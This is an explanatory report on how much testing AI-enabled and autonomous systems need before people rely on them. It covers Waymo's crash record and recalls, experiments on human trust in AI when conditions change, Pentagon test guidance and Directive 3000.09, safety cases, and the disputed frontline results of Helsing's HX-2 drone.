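Long operation in familiar places reveals some rare faults. KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes* describes a 2024 recall after two collisions in Arizona in which the software may have wrongly predicted the movement of a towed vehicle. Another recall followed a crash into a wooden utility pole in Phoenix. A third, in 2025, followed 16 minor collisions over about two years with gates, chains and similar obstacles.

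### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Against these failures stands a very good crash record. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. To June 2026, the crash rates per million miles were:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
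| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

By this estimate, human drivers covering the same distance would have had 841 more injury crashes. The total distance is close to the 275 million death-free miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated. However, Waymo's published categories combine deaths with serious injuries, and the software changed repeatedly over that distance.

Waymo counts all the crashes in its mandatory reports to NHTSA, regardless of fault. The crash rates for human drivers come from police records and traffic volumes, excluding freeways. Waymo raises the human injury rate because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. It also weights the human rates toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since some areas have more crashes than others.

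The first adjustment relies on a national estimate, which may not fit these five cities. But without it, the human rate would be about 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. The comparison for serious injuries uses no such adjustment.

An outside study supports this. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The study covered about 50 million driverless miles. According to Carrier Management (2026), Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the sample there was small.

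In Waymo's own figures, those three cities rank differently, and San Francisco has the largest reduction in injury crashes (90%). The two analyses count different crashes, and Waymo's weighting by area may also affect the ranking. The existence of an overall advantage is therefore more certain than its size in any one city.

Raw crash counts can be misleading. Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, but the crash rate per mile has been falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

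The human benchmark is an average that includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that the cars drive better than a careful person. Waymo has made that stronger claim about one crash. On 23 January 2026, one of its cars in Santa Monica hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The child had minor injuries. Waymo stated that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Federal investigators also give the initial speed as 17 mph, but the 14 mph estimate comes from Waymo's own model.

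### Why a low crash rate can hide serious failures

The crash rate leaves out most of the failures described above. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or from its cars' entries into closed freeway lanes. A car can also block an ambulance without crashing, and The Verge Today notes that such delays rarely appear in the data Waymo must report to the federal government.

Even if these failures had caused injuries, the average would barely have changed. A rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million miles is about 182 crashes. If each of the 13 cars that entered construction zones in April and May 2026 had injured someone in a crash, Waymo's count would have risen to about 195, and the reduction compared with human drivers would have fallen from 82% to 81%.

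For a road worker, the more useful figure is how often cars that encounter a closed lane enter it. Nobody can calculate that rate from the June filing, because it gives the number of entries but not the number of closures that cars handled correctly. The rate could be high even if the cars are much safer than human drivers on an average mile, because closures make up so little of the driving.

The human benchmark excludes freeways, and the 271.3 million miles all come from the five listed cities, which do not include San Antonio. The 82% figure is therefore good evidence about city streets in those cities, but much weaker evidence about a flooded road in San Antonio or a closed lane on a freeway.

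### Adding one condition at a time

Aurora, an American developer of driverless trucks, started with a narrower domain. It began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, in daylight and good weather. It added night driving that summer and planned to add rain afterwards. An operator that adds one condition at a time can more easily trace a new failure to its cause. It can also stop driving in that condition without suspending the whole service, as Waymo did with freeways.

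Even with this approach, testers still need to look for corner cases, such as a line of cones on a wet road at night. Darkness, rain and roadworks alone make eight combinations to test, since each can be present or absent.

A separate testing period also does not guarantee that the operator will find the important failures. Waymo tested on California freeways for at least 15 months before it carried passengers on them, but the problem with closed lanes became apparent only months later.

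Aurora may also meet problems that come with fleet size. It plans to add 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026 and to have 30,000 by 2030, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). A few trucks that drive well at night and in rain can't show what will happen when a storm or a closed highway stops hundreds at once.

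## How does people's trust respond when conditions change?

When an AI system moves to a new place, its users often keep the opinion of it they formed elsewhere. A passenger who has taken a hundred uneventful robotaxi rides on city streets has little reason to expect trouble at a closed freeway lane. Psychologists have studied how such opinions form for decades, but fewer experiments have tested what people do when a model's inputs or accuracy change.

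### Where trust comes from

Lee and See describe three kinds of information on which people base their trust in automation: performance (how well the system does its task), process (how it works) and purpose (why its developers built it). Moving a system to a new environment can change its performance without changing its process or purpose. A user who trusts the system mainly because a respected laboratory built it therefore has no obvious reason to reconsider that trust.

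Lee and See also consider how specific a person's trust is. Trust has high temporal specificity if it follows moment-to-moment changes in what the system can do, and low if it follows only long-run changes. It has high functional specificity if the person trusts some of the system's functions more than others. An analyst whose trust is specific in both ways might trust Maven to find buildings but not people, and trust it less on a snowy day.

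In a 2015 review, Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir divided trust in automation into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines. Situational trust depends on the setting, including task difficulty, risk and the operator's workload. Learned trust comes from the system's reputation and from experience with it. Pak and colleagues (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, consider this framework the most detailed account of how trust may depend on the field in which people use a system.

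When a system moves to a new site, conditions change at once, but operators' learned trust still reflects the old site. If the new site is busier, operators may even rely on the system more, although they have learned nothing new about it.

### A simple updating rule

Suppose a user's trust is a number between 0 and 1, their estimate of how often the system is right. The simplest way to update it is a running average:

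new trust = old trust + (result − old trust) / (n + 1)

The result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and n is the number of earlier uses. If trust is at 95%, a failure after 20 uses lowers it by about 4.5 percentage points, but a failure after 1,000 uses lowers it by only about 0.1.

Now suppose the system moves to a site where it is right 60% of the time. After N uses at the old site and k at the new one, trust is on average:

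(0.95N + 0.60k) / (N + k)

Trust falls to 65% only when a user has six times as many uses at the new site as at the old one. A user with 100 uses at the old site would need 600 at the new one, and a user with 1,000 would need 6,000. Someone who recognised that the new site was different could start a new average there and would have a rough estimate of the system's reliability after a few dozen uses.

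Users usually give failures more weight than successes. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) cites work on a simulated factory line in which failures affected users' trust more than successes did. It also cites experiments in which people stopped trusting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it predicted better than humans did.

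It is reasonable for users to give a failure somewhat more weight than a success. Suppose a user doesn't know whether a system is right 95% or 60% of the time. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of 95% by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. Each failure divides them by 0.40/0.05, or 8. It therefore takes between four and five successes to offset one failure.

Too much weight leads to the opposite error. If the user counts every failure three times, trust settles at:

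p / (p + 3(1 − p))

where p is the system's true success rate. That gives 86% for a system that is right 95% of the time and 33% for one that is right 60% of the time. After 100 uses at the old site, this user's trust would reach the correct level of 60% after only about 60 uses at the new one. But it would then keep falling, and the user might reject a system that is still right more often than not.

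These calculations assume that users see every result. If they notice only a quarter of the errors at the new site, the system appears right 90% of the time, and the plain running average settles at that figure no matter how long they use it. A user who switches the system off sees no results, so their distrust can persist after an update fixes the fault.

### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

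Someone at a new site may have both the developer's test score and a few results of their own. Yin and colleagues tested how laypeople combine the two. In their first experiment, 1,994 online workers each predicted whether 40 people at speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. After each answer, they saw a model's prediction and could change their own. Everyone saw the same model predictions, but the researchers told some groups that the model had scored 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% on earlier data and gave another group no figure.

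Participants got no feedback on individual predictions. After 20 tasks, a single screen showed them their own accuracy and the model's, which was 80% for everyone. Before this screen, the model's stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to its answer after first disagreeing with it, compared with about 1.4% afterwards. A ten-cent bonus for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

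A second experiment, with 757 participants, varied what the feedback screen showed. People who had seen the model get everything right still followed it more when its stated accuracy was 90% than when it was 60%, but the stated figure had no detectable effect on people who had seen the model score 55%. In a third experiment, with 1,042 participants, the stated figures were further apart, at 50% and 90%, and did have a detectable effect.

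The third experiment also comes closest to a change of conditions. The model was right on 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 tasks, depending on the group, and on 80% of the last 20 for every group. People who had seen the model do better in the first half followed it more in the second, although its predictions there were the same for all groups. For those who had seen 100%, the second half was like a move to a harder site, and they had no new results to help them correct their trust.

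People's trust also tended to rise if the screen showed that the model had been more accurate than they had, unless its accuracy was far below the stated figure. Operators who do badly in unfamiliar terrain might therefore come to trust a mediocre system. They would also seldom have such a clear comparison, because someone must establish the right answers before calculating either score.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

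Chiang and Yin (2021) studied reliance on machine-learning models under covariate shift in *You'd Better Stop!*. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, report that the study found people relied on the model more for out-of-distribution inputs, even though it performed worse on them. One possible reason is that people feel less sure of themselves on unfamiliar inputs.

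Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, got mixed results from three tasks, each with 1,296 online workers. In one task, workers predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of release before trial, and in another, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the third, they predicted a person's profession from a short online biography.

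The models for defendants were trained only on people aged at least 25 or 26, and the model for biographies only on texts of at least 281 characters. Each participant judged ten cases like the training data and ten unlike it, which were either younger defendants or shorter biographies. Most groups first practised on five or six examples and saw the right answer to each. The table shows the accuracy of the models and of people working without them.

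| Task | Model, familiar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases | People, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release before trial | 68.4% | 55.0% | 60.9% | 55.9% |
| Reoffending | 65.5% | 56.1% | 60.0% | 54.5% |
| Profession | 84.1% | 76.6% | 63.5% | 68.4% |

In the tasks about defendants, participants agreed with the model roughly 10 points less often on unfamiliar cases. Agreement also fell in a control group that never saw the model's predictions, so at least part of the drop must have come from people and the model independently reaching different answers about young defendants, rather than from well-calibrated trust. In the reoffending task, two of the three groups that saw the predictions while deciding showed no significant drop.

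With biographies, agreement was higher on the unfamiliar cases, but by less than 4 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that people turned to the model because a short text gave them too little to go on. This explanation would fit Chiang and Yin's result. However, people working alone were more accurate on the short biographies than on the long ones, so if it is right, they must have underestimated their own accuracy on the short ones.

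Some participants could also edit a case, for example by changing a defendant's age, and watch the prediction change. This interactive explanation did not reduce agreement with wrong predictions compared with only highlighting the important details, but people found it more useful in the tasks about defendants. Users' belief that an explanation helps is therefore weak evidence that it helps them rely on the AI more appropriately.

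In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues found that people don't vary their corrections to an AI's predictions enough between usual and unusual inputs. Participants who faced both kinds ended up 2.4 to 2.8 times as far from the best possible prediction as those who faced only one kind. A site with occasional unusual inputs, such as a road where it sometimes snows, could therefore be harder for users than one where every input is unusual.

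### Bird-watchers, test pilots and robot operators

Some users outside the laboratory rely on AI more in some cases than in others. In *Humans, AI, and Context*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 active users of Merlin, a free phone app from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings. Most trusted the app, partly because of the lab's reputation, but they did not accept every identification.

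Users of a bird identification app were more willing to believe it when it named a common local species than a rare one, and more sceptical about birds that even experts find hard to tell apart. Some compared their photo with reference pictures or asked other birders. A few disregarded any answer they could not verify.

These checks work best for people who know the local birds. Much of a birder's knowledge doesn't apply on another continent, and the app may be less accurate there if it had fewer training examples of the local species. Beginners lack this knowledge even at home. One said the app had been perfect as far as they knew, but added, "I don't know enough to know if it would be making mistakes".

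Kim and colleagues also asked users whether they would recommend Merlin to a vet who could not identify a sick bird. One user with a strong background in AI doubted that it would work, because its training data probably didn't include sick birds. Another pointed out that sick birds are often young, which makes them harder to identify. But a third said they would definitely have used it, because doing so had become second nature. The study included only active users, so it left out anyone who had tried and rejected the app.

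An AI dogfighting program developed by DARPA, the US military's research agency, easily beat a human pilot in a simulator. DARPA then put it in a real aircraft with an experienced test pilot on board, who could disable it and take control. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that many of the new manoeuvres that had excited the developers in simulation led the pilots to switch the program off.

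Wallin gave no counts, and it is unclear whether the manoeuvres were dangerous or merely unfamiliar. The program could have learned to take risks in a simulator, where a crash hurts nobody, that were unsafe in a real aircraft. If so, the pilots were right to switch it off. But doing so also ended the test, so they could not see how the manoeuvre would have turned out. Wallin recommends involving operators early in development instead of waiting for operational testing. Developers might then hear such objections before the first flight.

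A ground robot and its remote operator can assess the same terrain differently. *Tele-Traversability* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the operator judges the ground from delayed and incomplete information, while the robot uses sensors on the spot. The operator may reject a route the robot could manage, or override its warning based on past experience. Experienced operators tend to predict better how a robot will handle terrain, while beginners often choose cautious strategies when unsure.

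Feng and colleagues' survey describes this overlap between remote operation and terrain assessment as relatively unexplored, and proposes measuring how closely the operator's and the robot's judgements agree. A route could still be unsafe when they agree, because both could misjudge the same patch of mud.

### Overreliance and rejection

The same group of users can make both errors. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors diagnosed 30 written cases each. For each case, they gave a first answer, saw an AI's diagnosis and its stated confidence, and then made a final decision. They learned the correct diagnosis after every case and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

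The doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% when it was higher. These figures cover only cases in which the AI disagreed with the doctor's first answer.

The simulated AI was correct about 71% of the time, and conditions did not change during the experiment. Trust still varied, even though the doctors had far better feedback than most users get in the field. Some of the variation probably came from chance runs of good or bad advice. The link between trust and error may partly reflect differences between doctors, since the researchers did not assign trust levels at random.

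People can also reject good advice without distrusting the system. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that participants gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement and less because they were underconfident in the AI. Better information about the AI's accuracy would probably correct only part of this underweighting.

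The same fault can lead some operators to trust an AI too little and others to trust it too much. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes a hypothetical air traffic controller whose AI recommends a landing order that the controller can't understand in the time available. If this happens repeatedly, the controller may ignore every recommendation or follow them all without understanding them. One cause the paper identifies is data at the edge of the conditions engineers designed the system for, so moving a system to a new environment could produce this problem.

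Bad AI advice can do harm even when an expert is on hand. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) reports that bad AI predictions tend to make human experts perform worse.

### Do warnings, confidence displays and stated limits help?

Telling people when an input is unusual seems to help a good deal. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, a warning on unusual inputs reduced participants' distance from the best prediction by 35% on average. A message endorsing the AI on usual inputs reduced it by 28%, and the two together by 49%. The benefits persisted for inputs only slightly outside the range of the training data.

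Even with a 49% reduction in the first experiment's gap, people facing a mix of inputs would still be about 25–40% further from the best prediction than people facing only one kind. The warnings appeared when values fell outside the training range, which is easier to define for a table of numbers than for drone video. In the field, a warning can help only if a detector picks up the unusual input.

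Confidence displays have given less encouraging results. In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria* (2025), Harris, Capiola and colleagues tested one with 130 online participants, who supervised a model that sorted pictures into cats and dogs. Each set of 15 pictures included five errors, all marked with a yellow border to show low confidence, and participants had 18 seconds to correct them. Some participants saw errors only on cats and dogs, while others saw errors on squirrels and other small mammals that the model had not learned to classify.

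People who saw the model make errors on animals it hadn't been trained on felt they understood it better and made their corrections faster. But they corrected fewer errors, and they were no more or less willing to rely on the model.

These displays also flagged every error as low-confidence. Users can't expect that after a system moves to a new environment, because a model may give wrong answers with high confidence on unfamiliar inputs, as the Air Force targeting program did. Harris and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which novices rated inaccurate but confident models as the least trustworthy and also performed worst with them. The novices apparently recognised that something was wrong but could not tell which answers to correct.

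Agarwal and colleagues concluded that the AI should decide the cases it is confident about, while people decide the uncertain ones with access to its predictions. They also found that people make less effort when they see a confident prediction. This division of work would be risky if moving to a new environment left the AI overconfident.

Another approach is to have users define in advance where they will trust a model. Lai and colleagues asked 240 online participants to write keyword rules for a model that detects abusive comments. The model then acted only on comments containing those keywords, which made its decisions more precise than when it worked alone. When the model had been trained on comments from the same community, the combination also did better than deleting or reporting every comment with a keyword. When it had been trained on other data, the rules still improved the model,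 but using the keywords alone worked better. Operators who deploy a system in a new environment may likewise find that a simpler method works better.

Srinivasan and Thomason adjusted what an AI showed users according to how much they trusted it. If a user's trust was 4 or lower, the AI added an explanation supporting its answer. If it was above 8, the AI gave reasons why the answer might be wrong. Across tasks with doctors and laypeople, the supporting explanations reduced rejection of correct answers by 13–31% when trust was low, and the reasons for doubt reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10–23% when trust was high. In a test with laypeople, making highly trusting users wait ten seconds before deciding also reduced overreliance.

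The timing of explanations mattered, because doctors who saw supporting explanations on every case became less accurate. But participants in these experiments reported their trust after every decision, which would be impractical in most jobs, and the researchers could not estimate trust accurately enough from behaviour alone.

The method also assumes that very low trust is a mistake. If the AI is right only 40% of the time at a new site, low trust could be well calibrated, and explanations supporting the AI's answers could persuade users to accept more of its errors.

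## How do operators decide that a system has been tested enough?

A trial can put a statistical upper bound on a system's failure rate, but somebody still has to decide whether that bound is low enough. Usually three parties share the decision: the developer that releases the system, an authority that approves it, and the unit, company or clinic that uses it. They see different evidence and have different things to lose.

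| Who decides | Evidence they mostly see | Risk of waiting | Risk of going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own test scores, simulations and logs | Lost sales to a faster rival | Recalls, lawsuits and cancelled orders |
| Approving authority | Reports and arguments that others prepared | Users keep a worse method for longer | Blame for a failure it allowed |
| User | A few local trials and colleagues' experience | Losses that the system could have prevented | Harm to its own people, its patients or bystanders |

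The developer usually knows the most about the model and the least about the next site, while the reverse is true of the user. A hospital that buys an alert model may both approve and use it, which makes it easier to combine evidence about the model with evidence about the site. For example, the four health systems that tested Epic's second sepsis model had first tuned it on their own past patients.

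An approving authority has a reason to be too cautious. If it approves a bad system, the failures can be traced to its decision, but few people will notice the losses from delaying a good system by a year. In September 2026 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tried to correct this for defences against drones. He told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Officials who reject a request must sign an explanation, and they are to give interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk.

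### What the US military's guidebooks ask of testers

The US military tests new systems in two main ways. In developmental testing, test teams check a system against its requirements while engineers are still building it. In operational testing, representative users use the system for realistic tasks in the environment where it is meant to operate. The Pentagon issued two guidebooks on developmental testing in 2025, one for AI-enabled systems and one for autonomous systems, which act physically without continuous human control.

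The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats the amount of testing largely as a question of coverage, meaning the range of conditions under which testers understand the system. Repeating one test shows how much the results vary under the same conditions, but little about the system under other conditions. The guidebook warns that testers who use only ideal conditions or simple scenarios will overestimate what a system can do.

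Testers cannot cover every combination of conditions a system might meet. The guidebook lists weather, terrain, background clutter, friendly forces and enemy actions among the relevant factors, and estimates that their combinations could run to billions or trillions. Thirty factors with only two settings each give about a billion. Testers of a conventional vehicle can leave some of this variety to the judgement of the driver, who notices ice and slows down. An autonomous vehicle has to make that adjustment itself, so testers have to check whether it does.

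The Department of Defense's earlier guidebook, on AI-enabled systems, explains why results from a sample of those combinations are hard to generalise. A small change in the input can change a model's output, and the output depends in complicated ways on the training data. Developers also tend to change the system's configuration quickly, so a result may describe a version that no longer exists. The guidebook recommends that testers join a project early and supplement physical tests with formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a component has a given property.

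It also lists calibrated trust and how well people and machines work together as things to test. The later guidebook distinguishes trust, which varies from person to person, from trustworthiness, a property of the system that testers can measure more objectively. It calls for testers to establish when the system works, when it does not, and when nobody knows whether it will. An operator who receives only an overall score cannot adjust their trust to the conditions, so the most useful things to tell operators are probably when the system fails and when its performance is unknown.

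Neither kind of advice sets a pass mark. The autonomous systems guidebook cites Goodhart's law as a reason for caution about fixed numbers in policy. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. If a rule required 1,000 successful runs, a developer could collect them all on the easiest route.

### Directive 3000.09

Weapons are also subject to the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

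If a weapon needs review, three senior officials must approve it before formal development begins, and three must approve it before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

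The officials expect realistic developmental and operational tests, including an analysis of unanticipated behaviour. The Pentagon's director of operational testing evaluates whether the tests give "sufficient confidence" that the developer has minimised the probability and consequences of failures, but the directive does not specify how much confidence is sufficient.

The military service that owns a weapon must watch for changes in the system or its environment that call for more testing. Approval for one theatre therefore does not settle whether the same weapon is ready for another.

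The rules that apply to a system under the directive may also depend on how a unit plans to use it, and units can change their plans faster than officials can review them. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. The military treats it as semi-autonomous because, in practice, an operator reportedly makes the final decision to attack. Software like the first version of Maven, which marked objects for analysts to check, is not a weapon and probably falls outside the directive.

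A presidential memorandum signed in June ordered an updated version of the directive and a yearly review of key guidance, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Just Security reports that the deadline was 90 days, which passed by the end of September. As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

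### Safety cases for driverless cars

Developers of driverless cars often organise their evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is built around the safety case and doesn't require a set number of test miles. Developers who follow it state their safety claims, explain why they should hold, attach evidence and let an independent assessor look for gaps.

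For example, the top claim of the argument might be that a car is acceptably safe on city streets in wet weather. That depends on smaller claims that the car detects standing water, judges its depth well enough, and stops when the water may be too deep. Each needs its own evidence. Waymo's car in San Antonio failed on the third claim, stopping. An assessor who read the argument line by line could have asked for evidence that the car would stop.

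The same exercise helps when a developer adds freeways to a service that has driven only on city streets, because writing out the claims shows which parts of the old record still apply.

Waymo's published method for approving a software release also uses several criteria, including simulated collision tests and predicted crash risk, rather than a single mileage target. Senior staff make the final judgement. This process did not prevent the school-bus failures that followed the August 2025 release. A safety case, which the developer normally writes, can only contain the hazards its writers thought of. An assessor can quite easily reject weak evidence for a listed claim, but needs more imagination to notice that a claim is missing.

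The Pentagon's autonomous systems guidebook recommends the same kind of argument, which it calls an "assurance case". According to the guidebook, no single testing method gives enough evidence, so testers should combine results from simulation, mathematical proof, live trials and later use. The argument has to be updated as new results arrive and when the software changes, because a case written for an earlier version describes a different system.

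### Technology readiness levels

Defence officials commonly summarise progress with technology readiness levels, a scale NASA developed that runs from 1, when scientists have observed the basic principles, to 9, when the finished system has succeeded in real missions. Level 6 means developers have demonstrated a prototype in a relevant environment, and level 7 means they have demonstrated one in an operational environment.

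The scale suits hardware whose behaviour engineers can predict from physics. If they know how a valve works and have tested it at −20°C and 40°C, they can usually predict what it will do at 10°C. The autonomous systems guidebook points out that a machine-learning component may have no physical model that consistently predicts its outputs. A detector could therefore reach level 9 over desert without any evidence that it works over snow.

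A technology readiness level records that a demonstration succeeded, but not how often the system would succeed in repeated demonstrations. The scale is also designed for technology that matures in one direction, but retraining can improve a model in one condition and make it worse in another.

A readiness level would be more informative if it came with a version number and an operational design domain, such as "level 7 for version 12, in dry open country by day". Readers would then be more likely to treat it as the result of one test than as a rating of the technology as a whole.

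### Comparison with the present method

*Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a report for the Air Force by a committee of the US National Academies, concluded that how much testing is enough depends on context. The relevant factors include urgency, risk, scale, how predictable the system must be, and how ready the technology and its users are. The committee gave end-users as much say as developers and official testers in deciding what is enough. It also expected users to judge every AI system against how well they performed before AI.

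The Air Force had little precedent to follow. The committee found that the Air Force had not yet bought any modern AI through its standard process for major programmes, except possibly in classified programmes.

The testing needed also depends on the kind of system. A developer can prove fairly easily that a route-planning algorithm is correct, but a neural network that detects targets has quite different weaknesses. When a pilot and an AI share control of an aircraft, testers have to examine the two together, because mismatches between them are hard to anticipate or simulate, and a good test of the software alone could miss them.

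Comparison with the present method is sensible, since refusing an imperfect system leaves people with whatever they use now. But the comparison has to come from the right conditions. Suppose that analysts find 70% of vehicles in any weather, while new software finds 85% in clear weather and 40% in snow. Then, if w is the share of vehicles that appear in snow:

software's average = 85% − 45w points

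The software finds more vehicles overall than the analysts do as long as fewer than a third of the vehicles are in snow. When 10% are in snow, it finds 80.5% of all vehicles. When 60% are in snow, it finds 58%, and the unit would have done better to keep its analysts. A user who correctly judged the software better in autumn could be wrong by January because more of the vehicles would be in snow.

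Users also need to know how well the current method works. Maven's team had no baseline for human analysts when it began testing, so early users had to compare the software with their own impression of how well they performed. People who overrate their own judgement, as participants in the fact-checking experiment did, will expect too much of the software, while tired analysts with far too much video to watch may expect too little.

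### Local trials, colleagues' word and urgency

Users' own trials are attractive because they take place in the right terrain, with the right operators, and include problems that a test range may lack, such as enemy jamming or a badly charged battery. Their weakness is their small size. A unit may decide whether to trust a drone after a dozen flights in one week, all in the same weather.

Operators can also learn from colleagues' experience with little effort. Users of the bird identification app asked other birders about doubtful identifications, and soldiers presumably do much the same with equipment. A recommendation is most useful if the colleague explains where and how they used the system. If a unit in a dry southern sector reports that a system works, that is poor evidence that it will work for a unit in a northern forest. Ten units repeating one unit's opinion provide no more evidence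 than that unit's report alone.

The Pentagon has made a formal version of this practice compulsory for defences against drones. ExecutiveGov reports that when another service or agency has cleared a configuration, use or test result, approvers must use its documents to speed up approval for commanders facing the same threat. The services cannot repeat a safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This avoids duplicated work, but a system reviewed in one climate could be used in another without a new safety review if approvers don't treat the difference as a material change. The summary mentions shared threats and uses but not shared terrain or weather.

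Urgency can justify less testing, because delay can also cause casualties. In the first weeks of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, a careful evaluation of Maven's retrained algorithms would probably have finished too late to help. Using the algorithms without that evaluation may well have been right, but the urgency did not make them more accurate. An urgent approval should therefore expire, or at least come up for review, when the emergency is over. The interim and time-limited approvals in Hegseth's memo allow for this.

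In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published survey answers from ten officials working on ten military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of them said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in an operational environment.

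Finding risks is part of a tester's job, so that result is less alarming than it sounds. The other four teams may have safer systems, or may not have looked as hard. Some projects were also at an early stage, and ten is a small sample of the more than 300 under way. The officials were also builders, so their answers don't show how a unit decides to rely on a system it receives.

### The HX-2 drone in Ukraine

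In one disputed case, the developer's evidence differed widely from the user's. Helsing, a defence company, agreed in 2024 to supply Ukraine with 4,000 strike drones. According to Kyiv Post, it delivered about half of them as an earlier model, the HF-1, and the two sides were then converting the contract to the newer HX-2.

On 19 January 2026, Bloomberg reported that only 25% of HX-2 drones could launch in frontline tests by Ukraine's 14th Regiment. Bloomberg relied mainly on a presentation from Germany's Defence Ministry, but also spoke to five people familiar with the drones' performance. European Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (2026) dates the presentation to 20 November 2025. According to the presentation, the drones also lacked the components for three promised AI functions: steering during the flight, steering in the final approach,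 and recognising targets by sight.

The German newspaper WELT reported a second set of figures, which Militarnyi relays in *German HX-2 Drones in Ukraine Prove Only 35% Accurate*. They come from a Ukrainian document in which the HX-2 hit its target in five of 14 cases. According to the document, the problem was more unstable video, limited ability to acquire targets and awkward touch controls than Russian air defences.

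Helsing rejected Bloomberg's account the same day. Helsing (2026) stated that the frontline tests had succeeded, the HX-2 had then been approved for frontline use, and the unit that tested it had requested over 1,000 more. It also cited hit rates at or close to 100% in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya. The company told Bloomberg that it did not know of the presentation and denied a high rate of failed launches. A spokeswoman for the German ministry said that its management had neither reviewed nor approved the document. Ukraine would not comment on classified information.

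The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. A hit rate normally counts only drones that got into the air, so a near-perfect hit rate on a range in Kenya is compatible with many failed launches at the front. Three of Bloomberg's sources attributed those failures to the catapult. If they are right, the problem was mechanical, and no test of the AI would have found it.

WELT's figure is harder to reconcile with Helsing's. The sample is only 14 cases, but even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval (13% to 65%) is far below 100%. Conditions at the front may explain much of the difference. If all 14 drones had launched, and both figures applied to the same batch, only about 9% of the drones that soldiers tried to launch would have hit anything, but no public source establishes either condition.

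If the AI components were missing, none of these frontline figures measure how well Helsing's AI works in Ukraine. Adding the components later would create a system that needed its own trials, and the earlier results, good or bad, would not fully apply to it.

Later reports are more favourable. *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (Rozouvan, 2026) reported in October that more Ukrainian units wanted the drone. 24 Kanal's *Альтернатива Starlink чи маркетинг* reports that operators had flown thousands of combat missions with it since October 2025 and thought it resisted jamming well. However, analysts at the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express cautioned that these statements are hard to check. *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (Höller, 2026) reports that the HX-2 and a second German attack drone passed live-fire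 trials in November.

Orders measure reliance, however, and units can have several reasons to place them. The HX-2 uses its own radio link and doesn't need a Starlink satellite terminal. SpaceX, which owns Starlink, had limited moving terminals to about 160 km/h, which hampered some fast Ukrainian drones. A unit could reasonably want the HX-2 to avoid that limit, even if it still missed fairly often.

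### Should test results or field use decide?

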